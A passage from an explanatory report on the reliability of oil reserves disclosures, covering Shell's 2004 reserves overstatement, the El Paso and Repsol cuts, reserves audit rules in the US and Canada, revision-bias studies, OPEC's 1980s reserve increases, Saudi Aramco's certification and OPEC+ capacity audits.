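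The accounting firms did not audit the reserves either. Companies published them in notes marked "unaudited". Dharan (2004), in *Improving the Relevance and Reliability of Oil and Gas Reserves Disclosures*, told Congress that analysts attributed over 70% of an energy company's market value to its proved reserves, yet accountants checked its cash and unpaid bills far more closely.

### What managers knew and when

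In 2000 and 2001 SEC staff published guidance on what "reasonable certainty" required, including a market and a commitment to develop. On 11 February 2002 van de Vijver's division warned Shell's managing directors in a note that the company's guidelines no longer fully matched the SEC's rules. The division estimated that about 1 billion barrels of oil equivalent was at risk from political, environmental or commercial obstacles, and another 1.3 billion from expiring licences. It did not recommend removing any of this 2.3 billion, which was about half of what Shell removed in 2004.

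Watts asked for a further presentation and, before it took place, told van de Vijver to leave "no stone unturned" in getting the 2002 replacement ratio above 100%. In July the managing directors heard that Shell probably would not need to remove reserves in the short term. In September Shell counted 380 million boe at Kashagan, a field in Kazakhstan, as proved, although it did not expect an investment decision before 2003. Without Kashagan, Shell would have reported a 2002 ratio of about 91% instead of 117%.

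By July 2003 the division's "Proved Reserves Exposure Catalogue" listed about 2.6 billion boe that broke or might break the SEC's rules. The division again recommended no action, this time arguing that Shell could roughly cancel out the exposure by starting to count the gas that it burned on site as fuel or flared off as waste. This might have kept the total steady, but Shell would have been counting gas that it would burn in place of gas that it had told investors it could sell. By 20 October the estimate of the burned gas had also fallen from about 1 billion boe to 300 million.

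Shell's audit committee, made up of outside directors, met the next day for a briefing it had requested on reserves. Its papers, written in August, said that the burned gas offset much or all of the exposure. The division's staff did not tell the committee that the estimate had fallen by 70%. They also left out the auditor's new "unsatisfactory" rating for Nigeria and the gap the Nigerian review had found.

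Van de Vijver wrote to Watts on 9 November that he was "sick and tired about lying" about the reserves. In early December his staff sent him a memorandum with legal advice that Shell had to tell investors without delay if management accepted that the 2002 figures were materially wrong. He replied that the document was "absolute dynamite" and "needs to be destroyed". Shell's lawyers made sure it was preserved, and the company announced the first correction five weeks later.

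Watts's lawyers argued that none of the earlier warnings had said Shell's reported reserves were false or should be removed, and that Watts ordered a thorough review after learning of two bad audits in November 2003. The SEC also found that the 2002 notes recommended no removals, but managers knew how much might be wrong nearly two years before investors did. Davis Polk concluded that the division's managers were playing for time, hoping that new contracts, licences or discoveries would make the old figures acceptable.

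### Penalties and repairs

Watts and van de Vijver resigned in March 2004 at the boards' request. Judith Boynton, the finance chief, stepped aside in April. Shell paid a $120 million penalty in the United States and £17 million in Britain, and promised to spend $5 million on a compliance programme. The SEC gave Shell credit for reporting the problem before any outside agency became involved. The FSA, the British regulator, later ended its enquiries into individuals without taking action (*UK's Financial Services Authority Closes Enquiries Into Shell Individuals*, 2005).

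Shell's repairs followed the failures closely:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Reserves counted in pay scorecards | Davis Polk recommended removing them, at least for a time |
| Auditor reported to the exploration and production division | Auditors report to group internal audit, with access to the audit committee |
| One part-time auditor | More staff, and regular use of outside reserves experts |
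| Visits every four years or more | Audits of every major operating unit each year |
| Guidelines looser than the SEC's rules | New guidelines that match them |
| Division managers decided what reached the top | Managing directors approve reserves and the audit committee reviews them each year |

Shell also hired Ryder Scott, a firm of reserves engineers, to help it review almost 300 fields with about 90% of its reserves, but this did not find everything. *Royal Dutch/Shell cuts reserves again* (Dittrick, 2005) reports that Shell removed another 1.4 billion boe in February 2005, bringing the total to 5.87 billion, or 30% of the reserves first reported for 2002. An analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie attributed the latest cut largely to technical adjustments. Checking an engineer's interpretation of the geology takes longer than finding missing contracts, which are fairly easy to spot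 once somebody looks for them.

### El Paso and Repsol

Other companies also cut their proved reserves in 2004, by between 2.5% and 32.3%, according to figures that Legault cites from the research firm John S. Herold. El Paso, an American gas company, and Repsol YPF, a Spanish oil company, made cuts as large as Shell's in proportion to their size.

| Company | First announced | Cut in proved reserves | Main reasons given |
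|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | January 2004 | 4.47 billion boe, 23% | Loose guidelines, uncommitted projects, unrealistic forecasts |
| El Paso | February 2004 | About 35% | Missing data, disappointing wells ignored |
| Repsol YPF | January 2006 | 1.25 billion boe, 25% | New law in Bolivia, better knowledge of fields |

At El Paso, as at Shell, managers wanted more reserves. The SEC (2008) alleged that a senior executive set aggressive targets and that district staff responded by counting gas too early. Unlike Shell, El Paso had given its staff a manual with the correct SEC rules. At Coastal, a company El Paso had acquired, a separate group of engineers certified the reserves. After the merger, El Paso gave that job to the vice presidents who ran the districts. Three of them signed false certifications, which the company's financial auditor relied on.

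El Paso should have discovered that its reserves were overstated sooner than Shell could, because El Paso was drilling wells while Shell's projects were still undeveloped. In 2002 El Paso expected its new South Texas wells to yield only 67% of the reserves it had estimated before drilling, and an engineer later put the figure at 39%. Yet the company did not lower its estimates for similar undrilled locations. It also assumed, based on an old study of one field, that output from many wells would eventually decline by as little as 7% a year. After ten years, a well declining at 7% a year still produces about 48% of its starting output, compared with 26% at 12.5%, a rate within the range El Paso later adopted. Correcting this assumption alone cut the district's proved reserves by at least a quarter.

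Like Shell in Oman, El Paso used a lower figure when that suited it. It persuaded county tax authorities that one Texas field held much less gas than it reported to the SEC, and paid less tax as a result. Tax rules differ somewhat from the SEC's, but the SEC thought the size of the gap should have prompted an investigation.

El Paso reduced its past earnings by $1.7 billion. The company and five former employees settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The former head of exploration and production agreed to pay $75,000 and the other four $40,000 each, according to the SEC's settlement announcement (2008).

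Repsol's case was partly different, because a government had changed the terms. Repsol YPF (2006) attributed 52% of its cut to Bolivia and 41% to Argentina. Bolivia's new hydrocarbon law added a 32% tax to an existing charge of 18%, and the company attributed 659 million boe, about half the cut, to contractual changes in Bolivia, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Repsol YPF cuts oil and gas reserves estimate by 25%*. A change in the law can make an honest estimate wrong, but the rest of the cut is harder to excuse, since Repsol also cited better knowledge of its fields, and the SEC's standard should make large downward revisions from new data rare. In the year before the announcement, Repsol had set up a reserves control group that was separate from its business units and reported to the audit committee, which Shell had lacked.

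An outside engineering firm, Huddleston & Co., evaluated El Paso's reserves every year, a safeguard that might have been expected to prevent the company's overstatement. Huddleston had also worked for Coastal, which El Paso later bought, and in early 1999 the firm's founder discussed some doubtful reserves with the executive who later ran El Paso's exploration and production. A year later another firm told El Paso that 412 billion cubic feet of Coastal's gas in Utah should count as probable, not proved. El Paso went ahead with the purchase and kept reporting some of that gas as proved until it sold the properties in 2002. El Paso told investors in its annual report that Huddleston had "reviewed" the reserves.

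## Independent reserves auditors in Canada and the United States

A company that tells investors that outside engineers have "reviewed" its reserves, as El Paso did, could mean any of several quite different services.

| Service | What the engineers do | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Process review | Examine the company's procedures and internal controls | Whether the procedures are adequate, with no opinion on the quantity of oil |
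| Reserves audit | Examine the company's data, methods and assumptions, and test part of its estimates | Whether the company's own total is reasonable |
| Evaluation | Estimate the reserves afresh | A total of their own |

SPE has published standards for this work since about 1980 and revised them in June 2019. The SEC's 2008 rules define an audit in much the same way. The auditor gives an opinion on the company's methods, the quality of its data, the thoroughness of its work, how it classified the oil and gas, and whether the quantities are reasonable. At Shell, classification would have mattered most. An auditor who accepted every geological estimate for the Gorgon field should still have objected to calling the gas proved, because Shell had no buyer for it.

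A process review would not have produced that objection, since the reviewer gives no opinion on the reserves. SPE warns companies not to present a process review to the public as equivalent to an audit. In an evaluation, the engineers make their own estimate of the reserves instead of judging someone else's. The engineers who evaluated the Chesapeake Granite Wash Trust at the end of 2019, for example, put its proved oil at 437,820 barrels. A reserves audit is generally less rigorous than an evaluation, although readers used to company accounts may expect an audit to be the most rigorous check available.

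Under SPE's 2007 standards, an auditor should have at least ten years' practical experience, including five in charge of reserves estimates. An outside auditor may not have a financial stake in the client or accept a fee that depends on the result. SPE also accepts auditors on the company's staff if they answer to senior management or the board and work separately from the people who run the fields. Shell's internal auditor did not meet this condition.

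### What counts as reasonable

SPE's standards allow a difference of up to 10% between the company's estimate and the auditor's. If the auditor's estimate is 100 million barrels, the company can report anything from 90 million to 110 million and still receive a favourable opinion. Shell's reported total for 2002 was about 30% above the figure after its first corrections, so an auditor who had covered the right fields and applied the SEC's rules should have rejected the reported total.

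The auditor may apply the 10% limit to the company's total, which lets errors in different fields cancel out. Suppose a company has ten fields and the auditor thinks each holds 10 million barrels. The company reports 15 million for four of them and 8 million for the other six. Each figure differs from the auditor's estimate by at least 20%, but the total is 108 million, within 10% of the auditor's 100 million.

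The limit also measures only how closely two sets of engineers agree. They usually work from the same company data, and if both assume that a field will yield 35% of its oil when it will yield 20%, the audit will find no difference between their estimates.

An audit may also cover only part of the reserves. According to Ryder Scott's *Reserves Audits*, clients can have the firm check only new discoveries and the largest revisions, or new discoveries and a third of the reserves each year, or the largest fields, which together hold 80% of the reserves. The SEC considered requiring auditors to examine at least 80% of the reserves covered by an audit, but decided that disclosing the percentage was enough. Ryder Scott's audit letter for AMH, a company with properties in Oklahoma, covers 96% of its proved reserves at the end of 2018. The auditors did not review AMH's economic analysis, although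 oil counts as reserves only if it is worth extracting.

### Why American audits stayed voluntary

The SEC came close to requiring audits in the late 1970s, when it planned to change how oil companies calculated their profits. *Oil & Gas accounting* (Schreider, 1980), a guide from the accounting firm Touche Ross, explains that companies would have listed proved reserves as assets on the balance sheet and counted changes in them as income. An error in the reserves would therefore have become an error in the profits. In September 1979 the SEC postponed the audit requirement for certain reserves information until financial years ending on or after 26 December 1980. Schreider thought the main obstacle to the new accounting method was the uncertainty of reserves estimates. In 2004 the reserves notes were still unaudited.

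The SEC again asked for views on compulsory audits or evaluations before its 2008 reform. Most commenters on the idea opposed it, including ExxonMobil, BP, Shell, the CFA Institute (an association of investment professionals) and a W. van de Vijver, presumably the former head of Shell's exploration and production division. Some argued that a company's own staff were usually better placed to estimate its reserves, particularly at large companies. Others argued that there might be too few qualified outside engineers. The SEC agreed with both points.

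The argument about staff is a better objection to compulsory evaluations than to compulsory audits, because an auditor checks the staff's estimate and does not replace it. The argument is also about what staff know, but managers at Shell and El Paso had an incentive to ignore that knowledge. The shortage of engineers was a more practical problem, but the SEC could have phased in the requirement, perhaps starting with the largest companies.

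Instead, the SEC requires a company to describe the internal controls on its estimates and the qualifications of the person mainly responsible for them. If the company tells investors that outsiders prepared or audited its reserves, it must also file a report from them. The report has to state how much of the reserves it covers, the main assumptions and methods, and, for an audit, the conclusions. A company that never mentions its outside engineers doesn't have to file their report, so it could commission an audit, dislike the result and not disclose it. Investors could not distinguish that company from one that had never hired an auditor.

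The filed report can be a short letter, because the full version contains data that companies want to keep private. Even an opponent in a legal dispute may struggle to obtain the full version. In New Mexico, Goodnight Midstream, which disposes of oilfield wastewater underground, was in a dispute with the oil company Empire over whether a rock formation held recoverable oil. Goodnight demanded Empire's reserves reports, suspecting that Empire might be telling the SEC and its banks something different. The chairman of the state's oil commission refused the request in June 2024 because it appeared to concern Empire's finances rather than the technical issues. In its *Expedited Motion for Reconsideration* (2024), Goodnight replied that SPE's standards require these reports to identify their methods and data sources, which was the technical evidence it wanted.

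### What Canada requires

Canadian securities regulators adopted a compulsory system, National Instrument 51-101, which took effect on 30 September 2003. The Ontario Securities Commission's *National Instrument 51-101 Standards of Disclosure for Oil and Gas Activities* (2023) requires an oil company to appoint at least one independent evaluator or auditor. An evaluator or auditor is independent if a reasonable person who knew all the relevant facts would think that no circumstance could interfere with their judgement. They must belong to a professional body that can suspend or expel members, and the company must give them all the information reasonably necessary for the report.

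The outside engineers report to the board of directors. Before approving the figures, the board or a committee of directors must meet the engineers and ask whether anything has restricted their work. If managers want to change engineers, the directors must find out why and whether there has been a dispute. The chief executive, another officer and normally two other directors sign a separate report accepting responsibility for the figures. If the engineers have a reservation about the figures, their report must explain it. A report with a reservation does not satisfy the rule if the company could have removed the cause, for instance by handing over missing data.

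The outside engineers must evaluate or audit at least 75% of the value of the company's proved plus probable reserves, and review the rest. The rule measures value as expected future income, discounted at 10% a year. At that rate, a barrel that will earn $10 in twenty years is worth about $1.49 today. Projects that will not produce for many years therefore count for little towards the 75%, even if they hold much of the company's oil. Many of Shell's doubtful reserves were in undeveloped projects like these, which might have received only the lighter review under the Canadian rule.

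Canadian companies must also explain each year why their reserves changed. They report technical revisions, which result from new information about existing fields, separately from changes due to prices, purchases or new drilling. Regulators can use these revisions to check whether a company's earlier estimates were too high.

### What Alberta's reviewers found

Many of Canada's oil companies have their headquarters in Alberta. In 2003 the province's securities regulator, the Alberta Securities Commission, hired its own engineer and geologist, both with long experience in reserves evaluation, and added a technician the next year. Its *Consolidated Oil & Gas Review Report* (2005) describes the first year of filings under the new system. Staff screened filings from 236 companies and examined 55 in detail, and 25 companies had to correct and refile.

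The refiling rate among these 55 companies, nearly half, cannot be generalized to all filings because staff chose 14 of the companies for filings that already looked deficient. Thirteen of those 14 had to refile, and the review of the remaining one was still unfinished. Of the other 41, which staff examined as part of other reviews, 12 had to refile. Most of the serious problems were at very small companies, and many involved missing forms or signatures, not geology.

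The commission's technical staff separately examined the evaluation reports of 91 companies and found most of them acceptable. But some engineers had overestimated the area each well would drain. Others had forecast output from a few recent months of good production and ignored the longer record. When comparing a field with its neighbours, some had used the best nearby wells instead of typical ones.

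Some engineers had also estimated proved reserves by fitting a line through past production. Such a line gives roughly the best estimate, so these engineers, even though they worked for outside firms, had in effect counted best estimates as proved, as Shell did in its mature fields.

The commission's staff could ask for supporting data and make companies correct their reports. They could also list doubtful reports and check their predictions later against new wells or production data.

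### Testing proved reserves against later revisions

If companies apply the standard of reasonable certainty, they should raise their estimates of proved reserves much more often than they lower them. Lee, Gomez and McVay (2020), in *Technical Revisions Reveal Overconfidence in US and Canadian Reserves Estimates*, tested this on filings by 34 companies in Canada and 32 in the United States from 2007 to 2017. They expected about 90% of technical revisions to proved reserves to be positive, and about 50% of those to proved plus probable reserves.

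| Estimate | Expected share of positive revisions | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 90% | 72% | 51% |
| Proved plus probable | 50% | 54% | Too few published figures |

Companies in both countries overstated their proved reserves by this test, and the American figures were more like best estimates than cautious ones. Ryder Scott's *Recent studies measure bias in production forecasts* points out that the American estimates were also within 1% of actual reserves. That would be excellent for a best estimate, but a company with many fields should usually recover noticeably more than its proved reserves.

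But the 90% target is too strict for some companies, because a single year of production data is rarely enough to establish how much oil a field holds. Suppose a field has proved reserves of 60 million barrels, a best estimate of 100 million and a standard deviation of 31 million, and a year of production data reduces the standard deviation by a tenth, to 28 million. The proved figure is now 36 million below the best estimate instead of 40 million, so it will rise unless the best estimate has fallen by more than 4 million.

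Assuming a bell curve, the change in the best estimate has a standard deviation of about 13.6 million, so the proved figure has only a 62% chance of rising, even if the engineer has made no mistake. For a company with 20 such fields and independent errors, the total has about a 91% chance of rising. The target therefore suits companies with many fields better than those with few. The 50% target for proved plus probable reserves does not have this problem, so the Canadian result of 54% is good evidence that those estimates were fairly well balanced.

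The gap between 72% and 51% cannot show how much compulsory independence helped, for several reasons:

- **Reporting categories.** Canadian companies must publish probable reserves as well as proved ones, so they have less reason to report less certain barrels as proved. Lee and his co-authors themselves suggest that the single American figure ends up between the two categories.
- **Outside engineers in both countries.** Many American companies hire them voluntarily, so the study did not compare audited companies with unaudited ones.
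- **Different data.** American companies combine technical and economic revisions. The researchers subtracted the effect of prices, but *A Review of Technical Revisions in Annual Information Form Filings for End 2003* (2005) notes that the American category also includes the results of development drilling.
- **Selection.** The American sample included only companies that published price revisions separately, and these may not have been typical.

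The Alberta commission's figures show how companies revised their end-2002 reserves during 2003. Most or all of the original estimates would have predated the Canadian rule, so the figures allow a rough comparison with the period before it.

| Product | Companies | Raised proved reserves | Change in total proved reserves | Change in total proved plus probable reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and medium oil | 138 | 40% | −5.3% | −0.4% |
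| Heavy oil | 44 | 36% | −19.7% | −14.9% |
| Gas | 155 | 30% | −8.9% | −4.3% |

The share of positive revisions to proved reserves was 30% to 40% in that first year, compared with 72% in the later study. This suggests Canadian estimates became more cautious. But the Alberta figures include many small companies. Canada also introduced new reporting rules, compulsory outside engineers and closer supervision at about the same time, and any of these three changes could have caused the improvement. Ryder Scott reports that Canadian companies became no better at judging uncertainty during the 11 years of the later study, so whatever helped may have had most of its effect early.

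### Norway's unscored forecasts

Oil companies in Norway have long had to give the government production forecasts, including low and high estimates, when they decide to develop a field. No public study had tested these ranges until Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues obtained the forecasts under a confidentiality agreement for *Production Forecasting* and compared them with what the fields produced. The data covered 56 fields approved between 1995 and 2017, of which 32 had usable ranges.

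The researchers ignored delays in starting production, which averaged 202 days, and looked at each field's first four years of output.

| Result over the first four years | If forecasts were unbiased | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Below the average forecast | About 50% | 84% |
| Below the low estimate | 10% | 59% |
| Between the low and high estimates | 80% | 31% |

About 30% of the fields produced less than half of the average forecast. Early government guidelines did not specify what probability the low and high estimates should represent, so some companies may have meant a narrower range. That could partly explain the last two rows, but not why so many fields produced less than the average forecast.

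These were forecasts of how quickly oil would flow, so they do not show that the companies overstated their reserves. From the sixth year on, the fields' average output was above the forecast, and after 20 years cumulative output was close to but still below the forecast. Most of the fields that reached their expected total needed more investment than originally planned, such as extra wells.

The companies' methods became much more sophisticated over the period, but their forecasts in 2017 were as poor as in the mid-1990s. Bratvold and his co-authors reject bad luck as an explanation, since it should have produced surprises in both directions. They suggest that some forecasters were honestly overconfident, while others exaggerated to get their projects approved. The optimism tended to increase after oil prices fell, when a project needed higher output to look profitable. This supports the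 idea that some forecasters exaggerated, although it is only a correlation. *Field features do not explain greenfield production forecasting bias*, a later study of 71 fields, found that characteristics such as size and geological complexity did not account for the bias.

The Norwegian government required forecasts with ranges, but nobody regularly published how the forecasts turned out. Canada's yearly account of technical revisions at least lets investors see which companies keep lowering their estimates. Bratvold and his co-authors recommend that companies compare each new project with the results of similar past ones and reward forecasters for accuracy.

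### Who pays the auditor

In Canada and the United States, the oil company chooses and pays its outside engineers. Saudi Aramco likewise hired the firm that audited its reserves before its share sale. An engineer who rejects a client's figures may lose the client, so even an engineer with no shares in the company may have a financial reason to avoid a dispute. In the United States, the company can also decide how much of its reserves the engineer will check.

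Ryder Scott (2004) defended this arrangement after the collapse of the American energy company Enron. Enron's accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from advising the company than from auditing it, and new rules then barred accountants from selling many other services to companies they audit. Harrell, who led Ryder Scott, argued that reserves engineers were not comparable to accountants because the law did not require them to be independent in the same sense. He was right about American law, but critics could argue that the lack of such a requirement is a flaw in the arrangement.

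In a later article, Ryder Scott's chief executive, Dean Rietz, said the firm tries to keep clients within the SEC's rules while "documenting full value of their assets as permitted". He added that the firm looks for upward revisions year after year, because the SEC disapproves of downward ones. A regulator that watches revisions can therefore give even an engineer paid by the client a reason to estimate cautiously.

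Accountants may provide another check. Purvis (2017), a petroleum engineer, told colleagues that changes to financial auditing rules would make accountants examine more closely whether engineers' methods and assumptions were reasonable. Purvis warned that the changes would also draw attention to conflicts of interest in reserves audits, and that some companies might need new engineering firms.

Companies have few firms to choose from. About 20 firms had prepared the evaluations that Alberta's technical staff examined, and five of those firms had prepared most of them. This concentration could make the engineers more independent, because a firm that earns 2% of its fees from one client can refuse that client's figures more easily than a firm that earns 40%. But if the five largest firms share an optimistic assumption, for example about how large an area each well drains, they could repeat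 the same mistake across much of the industry, and a company that switched from one to another would not discover it. Alberta's engineer and geologist were better placed to notice a shared mistake because they saw the work of all five firms and were not chosen by the companies.

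## OPEC reserves and the audit of Saudi Aramco

Alberta's regulator could demand well data because oil companies wanted to sell shares to the public. Nobody has the same leverage over a government that owns its oil and does not need outside investors, and such governments own much of the world's oil. Ali Hussain, a former researcher at the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), wrote in *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005) that OPEC members held more than two thirds of world reserves.

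### How states escape the rules

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Iraq, Iran and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) produce most of their oil through national companies. For decades these companies sold no shares abroad, so they filed no reserves reports with the SEC or its Canadian counterparts. Their governments announced a national total without having to explain how they had estimated it or whether they used SPE's definition of "proved". Saudi Arabia has kept its field data secret since at least 1982.

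State ownership alone does not exempt a company from reporting its reserves to the SEC. Petrobras of Brazil and Pemex of Mexico, both controlled by their governments, do so because they raise money from American investors.

A government can also restrict what foreign companies report about its oil. Under the SEC's 2008 reform, a company must list proved reserves separately for any country that holds at least 15% of its total. But it may leave out a country's figure if that country's government forbids disclosing it, or if the government forbids disclosing figures for a particular field and the national figure would reveal that field's reserves.

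Suppose a company has 10 billion barrels of proved reserves, 2 billion of them in a country that forbids disclosure. The company still counts the 2 billion in its total, but an exception lets it combine them with its reserves elsewhere on the same continent. Investors then cannot tell how much they would lose if that government seized the fields. Without the exception, the company might have to break either that country's law or the law that requires disclosure. AI developers could face the same problem if a government classified a data centre as secret.

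### The increases of the 1980s

Five OPEC members added 237 billion barrels to their reported reserves between 1984 and 1988, according to Hussain's count in Oil & Gas Journal. That is about 53 times the amount Shell removed in its first round of corrections. *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991*, which uses figures from the US government's energy statistics agency, dates three of the increases later.

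| Country | Hussain: year | Hussain: increase (billion barrels) | US data: year | US data: increase (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 26 | 1985 | 26 |
| UAE | 1986 | 64 | – | – |
| Iran | 1986 | 34 | – | – |
| Iraq | 1987 | 28 | 1988 | 53 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 85 | 1990 | 88 |

Most of the disagreement about dates probably comes from bookkeeping. One statistician may record an estimate for 31 December 1984 under 1984, while another records it under 1 January 1985. This would explain the one-year gaps for Kuwait and Iraq. The two-year gap for Saudi Arabia suggests that one compiler also took longer to adopt the new figure. The sources also differ on Iraq's reserves before the increase. Hussain's figures imply 72 billion barrels and the American figures give 47 billion, though both put the later total at 100 billion.

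### Quotas or cautious predecessors?

OPEC tries to support the oil price by limiting its members' output, and in the 1980s it based each country's quota partly on its reserves. Suppose five members each report 50 billion barrels and divide a total output of 15 million barrels a day in proportion to reserves. Each may produce 3 million. If one member doubles its reported reserves, its quota rises to 5 million and the others' quotas fall to 2.5 million. If the other four then double theirs, every quota returns to 3 million, and the group has reported 250 billion more barrels without finding any oil.

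The actual increases look much like this. They came within about four years of one another, without major discoveries, and at a time when falling oil prices should have made some oil uneconomic to extract.

The usual reply is that the old figures had been too low. Western companies ran these fields until governments took them over, mostly in the 1970s. The companies already had decades of supply, so they had little reason to spend money proving there was more. Even sceptics such as Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, petroleum geologists who expected world output to peak soon, accepted part of this argument. In *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998), they wrote that the inherited estimates were probably cautious, with a 90% chance of being met, and that some increase was justified, but they thought nothing justified an increase as large as the one OPEC members reported.

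The five countries' combined reserves rose by about 60%, from roughly 400 billion barrels. A change from cautious estimates to best estimates, like the one Shell made in its mature fields, might add about that much. But such a change doesn't easily explain why the UAE's reserves nearly tripled.

The two explanations are compatible, because low inherited figures could explain the size of the increases and quotas could explain their timing. If governments had only been correcting their predecessors' cautious estimates, they would probably have raised their figures at different times, as each finished studying its fields.

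After raising their reported reserves, some governments repeated the same total for years while still producing oil. Kuwait reported exactly 96.5 billion barrels every year from 1991 to 2002, while producing 7.8 billion. Iran reported 92.9 billion from 1986 to 1993, while producing 8.3 billion. For these totals to be correct, each country would have needed a reserves replacement ratio of exactly 100% every year. It is much more likely that nobody was updating the figures. They are therefore unreliable as estimates for any particular year, though the original increase could still have been justified.

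Another round of increases began in October 2010, when Iraq raised its estimate from 115 billion to 143 billion barrels. Within days, Iran raised its own from 138 billion to 150 billion. Iraq had no quota at the time, but its output was about to grow and other members would soon want it to accept one. *OPEC's reserves reflect politics* (Tippee, 2010) called the increases inevitably political but doubted they mattered much for supply. Before the increase, Iraq's reserves equalled 136 years of production. If 30% of them were fictitious, 95 years would remain, so investment would limit Iraq's output long before geology did.

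That argument works for someone forecasting supply over the next twenty years, but not for other OPEC members, who lose output to any country that exaggerates its share.

### What outsiders could work out

Matthew Simmons, an American investment banker, tried to learn what Saudi Arabia kept secret by reading about 200 technical papers on its oilfields, published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Engineers had written the papers to share methods with colleagues, so they contained details that the government would not have put in a reserves announcement. Simmons concluded in 2004 that Saudi output would soon decline, and that Aramco, the national oil company, might have damaged its largest fields by injecting too much water to maintain their pressure. He expected conclusive evidence within two or three years.

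Saudi output averaged 9.1 million barrels a day in 2004 and 9.2 million from 2005 to 2013. Simmons had good evidence that some reservoirs had problems, but engineers tend to write more papers about troubled reservoirs than about ones that perform well. He also could not learn from the papers how much Aramco would spend on new wells and undeveloped fields.

In January 2006 the newsletter *Petroleum Intelligence Weekly* reported that, according to leaked Kuwait Oil Company records, Kuwait had about 48 billion barrels of remaining reserves, proved and unproved together. The official figure was about 99 billion. Only about 24 billion of the 48 billion were fully proved.

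This is stronger evidence of exaggeration than anything Simmons had, because the lower figure came from the company that ran the fields. But readers of the newsletter had only totals, so they could not examine the well data or check whether the company had assessed every reservoir. Kuwaiti officials also stood by the higher figure.

Other outsiders, known as tanker trackers, record which ships load at a country's ports and estimate each cargo from the ship's size and how low it sits in the water. Adding domestic consumption and changes in storage to these exports gives an estimate of production. Lawler, Ghaddar and Astakhova (2025) report in *OPEC+ Members to Undergo Annual Oil Capacity Audit Under New Plan* that OPEC has long used outside estimates to check its members' output, a practice that grew out of old disputes over how much they were producing.

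These estimates can cast doubt on a country's production figures. Iraq reported output of nearly 4.9 million barrels a day for October 2026, while outside sources put it at 4.491 million (Hindustan Times, *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million*, 2026). But the estimates cannot show how much oil is left underground. A field that produces 1 million barrels a day will last 27 years if it holds 10 billion barrels and 82 years if it holds 30 billion, and tanker traffic could look the same in both cases for much of that time.

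An analyst with a long production record can sometimes make a better estimate of reserves. If wells run freely, their output eventually declines, and the analyst can estimate the remaining oil from the rate of decline. This method works badly for OPEC members because quotas often hold production below what the wells could deliver. When output falls, outsiders may not know whether the cause is depletion or a government-ordered cut.

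Production can still suggest that an old estimate was too low. Saudi Arabia reported reserves of about 170 billion barrels before raising the figure in 1988, then produced roughly 90 billion by the end of 2016. If the old estimate had been right, it would have had only about 80 billion left, or some 22 years of production, yet its output was near a record. This makes the old figure doubtful but does not confirm the new one of about 255 billion.

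### The certification of Saudi Aramco

In 2016 the Saudi government announced that it planned to sell shares in Aramco. Investors would want to know how much oil they were buying, and a government total that had barely changed for decades was unlikely to satisfy them. That August the Dallas engineering firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton began an independent evaluation. More than 60 of its specialists made their own estimates from Aramco's raw well and reservoir data, which was more demanding than a reserves audit as SPE defines it.

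The Saudi energy minister announced the audit's result in January 2019. Proved oil reserves in the area where Aramco operates were 263.1 billion barrels at the end of 2017, 2.2 billion more than the earlier official figure. Saudi Arabia's half of the reserves in a zone it shares with Kuwait brought the national total to 268.5 billion.

Aramco's prospectuses later that year were more specific about what DeGolyer had checked. The firm had evaluated reservoirs that Aramco believed held about 85% of the oil it had the right to produce, and its estimate for them was within 1% of Aramco's. The figures followed PRMS, not the SEC's rules, which did not apply because Aramco did not register its shares in the United States. The choice probably made little difference to the total, since Saudi oil costs only a few dollars a barrel to extract and would be profitable at almost any recent price.

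The terms of Aramco's concession mattered much more. Aramco reported that at the end of 2018 it had 201.4 billion barrels of crude oil and condensate (a very light oil that comes up with gas), and that the state had 261.5 billion in the same fields. Aramco counted only what it expected to produce in the 60 years it assumed its concession would last. The other 60 billion barrels belonged to the state, and shareholders had no claim on them. A similar cut-off in the SEC's definition caused the difficulty with Shell's licences in Nigeria.

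The 15% that DeGolyer did not evaluate is a fairly small weakness, because most of Aramco's reserves would remain even if none of that oil existed. The agreement to within 1% deserves more caution. Estimates of a single field are rarely that precise, so differences between reservoirs probably cancelled out in the total. The two teams also used the same data, and Aramco paid for the work. Outsiders received the conclusions and a short letter, but not the reservoir models.

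Still, the certification is the best evidence that any of the 1980s increases was broadly right. If Saudi Arabia had 263 billion barrels left at the end of 2017, after producing more than 90 billion since the start of 1988, it had roughly 350 billion recoverable barrels when it raised its estimate. In that case, the old figure of 170 billion was far too low. Better technology and later drilling may account for part of the difference, so Saudi officials may not have had good evidence for the increase when they announced it.

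Extending this result to Kuwait, Iraq, Iran or the UAE would be a mistake, because a government that expects a good result has more reason to invite engineers in than one that expects a bad result. Saudi Arabia also had a financial reason, since doubts about the reserves could have lowered the price when it sold 1.5% of Aramco for $25.6 billion in December 2019. The analyst Ellen Wald told CNBC that she thought the government wanted to end the controversy that Simmons had stirred up. But the government listed the shares only in Saudi Arabia, avoiding the continuing disclosure that a New York listing would have required.

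### Measuring capacity for OPEC+

OPEC now coordinates output with Russia and other producers as OPEC+. In November 2025 the group agreed to have outsiders assess how much each member could produce. It planned to use the results as its 2027 baselines, the figures from which it calculates quotas. OPEC defines a country's "maximum sustainable capacity" as the average output it can reach within 90 days and keep up for a year, including planned maintenance, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025).

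Capacity is easier to verify than reserves because a country could, in principle, open its wells and demonstrate it. But Lawler and colleagues point out that OPEC+ had not pumped freely for more than five years, so there was little recent evidence of how much any member could produce. The consultants also had to consider planned drilling and new projects, so capacity estimates, like reserve estimates, depended partly on forecasts.

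Russia, Iran and Venezuela, all under American sanctions, objected to an American firm doing the work, so OPEC+ divided it up:

| Members | Source of the capacity figure |
|---|---|
| 19 of the 22 members at the time | DeGolyer and MacNaughton |
| Russia and Venezuela | An Indian firm, apparently Shri Chandra Energy & Data Processing |
| Iran | Its average output from August to October 2026, as estimated by outside sources |

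According to ПРАЙМ's *ОПЕК провела заключительное совещание по оценке мощностей добычи* (2026), a Russian news report, OPEC named both firms in November 2026, but its announcement did not say which countries each had assessed. Iran chose its method before the United States went to war with it in February 2026. Iran's wartime output may be a poor measure of what its fields could produce in peacetime.

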